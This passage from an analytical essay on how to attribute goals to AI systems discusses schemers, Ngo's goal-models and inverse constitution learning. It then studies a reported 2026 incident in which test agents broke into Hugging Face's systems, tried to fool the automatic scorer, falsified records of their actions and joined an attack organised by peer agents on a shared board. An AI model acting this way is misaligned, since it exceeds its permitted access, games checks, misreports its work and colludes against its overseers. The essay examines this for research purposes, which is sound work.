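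In the essay's simplest case, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible. A reward-seeker pursues what causes selection. A schemer pursues something that being selected would help it get, such as long-term power. The third is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward. The essay gives one reason to expect something more unified than a patchwork. An agent facing a new kind of task may have no suitable narrow motive but still know what would earn reward, and training then strengthens the more general motive. According to the essay, though, even a schemer need not be coherent, and people too quickly assume that it has the same long-term goal in every context.

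The essay defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI, which training can strengthen, but treats motivations, a class of these patterns, as a description of behavior. If two motives that produce the same behavior in training, like those in the red-door mazes, lead to different behavior later, something in the network must differ. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes depending on what motivated it. This brings back at least part of the commitment to internal structure. The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motives.

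Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the 2022 definition of goals as favored outcomes, still treats goals as represented but changes what is represented. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), a goal is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function can give a number to any state of the world, but usually only on the basis of simple features. Someone building a great cathedral, by contrast, keeps moving toward a detailed ideal in which the parts fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world-model is.

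Ngo's account drops the explicit scoring function and makes search optional. It uses Demski's distinction between selection and control. A student who hopes to run a large company has to select among career plans, while a chief executive mostly steers the company. Ngo suggests that the criteria for selecting come from another control process, in which people keep their lives consistent with an identity such as "I'm a good person". One commenter objected that choosing a career is already control by Demski's standard, because the student can have only one career. The account also separates goals from beliefs less sharply. According to an explanation in the comments, both predict observations and actions, and they differ mainly in emphasis. This makes it harder to say what it would mean to replace an agent's goal and leave its knowledge alone.

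Another commenter offered a system that has a target but no scoring function. Developers train a network on records of play, tell it that the game ends in a win, and have it predict the moves. Apply this to the van. If 90 percent of recorded drivers took the bridge and 60 percent of them arrived on time, while 10 percent took the market and 90 percent of them arrived on time, then

> P(bridge | on time) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86

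A network that imitates punctual drivers takes the bridge 86 percent of the time, even though a search for the most punctual route would always take the market route. A language model that continues the text of a successful character may resemble this imitator more than the search. It would still reach its target often enough for people to say that it has a goal.

Accounts based on characters look for an aim in the principles that a character follows. *From personas to intentions* proposes "inverse constitution learning". Some developers write a constitution, a document of principles for the model to follow. Inverse constitution learning would work backward, as inverse reinforcement learning does, using a model's behavior, its explanations and traces of its internal processing to reconstruct the principles it follows in effect. This requires the use commitment and enough coherence to make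 a list of principles worth writing, but it doesn't require search. The behavioral evidence has the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which is a good reason to include the internal traces.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more skeptical, arguing that measures of goal-directedness indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulation. Its warning also applies to evidence from inside a network, since Lindsey and colleagues analyzed a simplified substitute network and grouped its features by hand. But whatever the bias features are called, suppressing them cut advice to vote from 56 percent of answers to none.

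### A motive read from transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterward, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the agents' goal as stealing the solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, later took part in an investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

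The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Many of the agents knew their tasks were impossible by the permitted method. They had already worked out the answers that would prove success, but they held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. A desire to pass, together with this false belief about the scorer, explains well why the agents kept working for days. A desire for the answers can't explain it, because they already had them. The explanation has the same structure as the one for the cleaning robot with the false belief about dirt.

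A desire to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn something, although recruiters often looked for agents with little left to lose. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions. The aim could therefore have been in the weights, in shared text that outlasted any one agent's run, or in the character of a helpful colleague. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same model, and over 90 percent of those that had already been active on the shared message board quickly joined the attack, so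 what they read there probably had a large influence on them.

The written reasoning deserves some weight as evidence. Agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, which suggests that they weren't writing it for the scorer. The investigators weren't sure why the agents treated the two differently. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, in what looked like small tests.

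This evidence supports attributing a motive to the agents in Dennett's sense of the aim and belief that best predict what they did. It also shows that agents can pursue an aim competently for days, using plans that they write down and compare. It doesn't show that the weights contain an objective, because transcripts and messages don't record activations. The investigators couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test, for example, whether it would simply hand in the answer if told that the scorer made no check. Their assignment didn't cover how training had produced the behavior.

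The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine which "motives" drove an incident and how they arose. Outside researchers would run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar episodes, and ideally remove parts of the data to see whether the behavior changed. Those experiments could trace a motive to the training that produced it. Researchers would need to edit the network itself to find what encodes the motive, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the model that pleased its graders.
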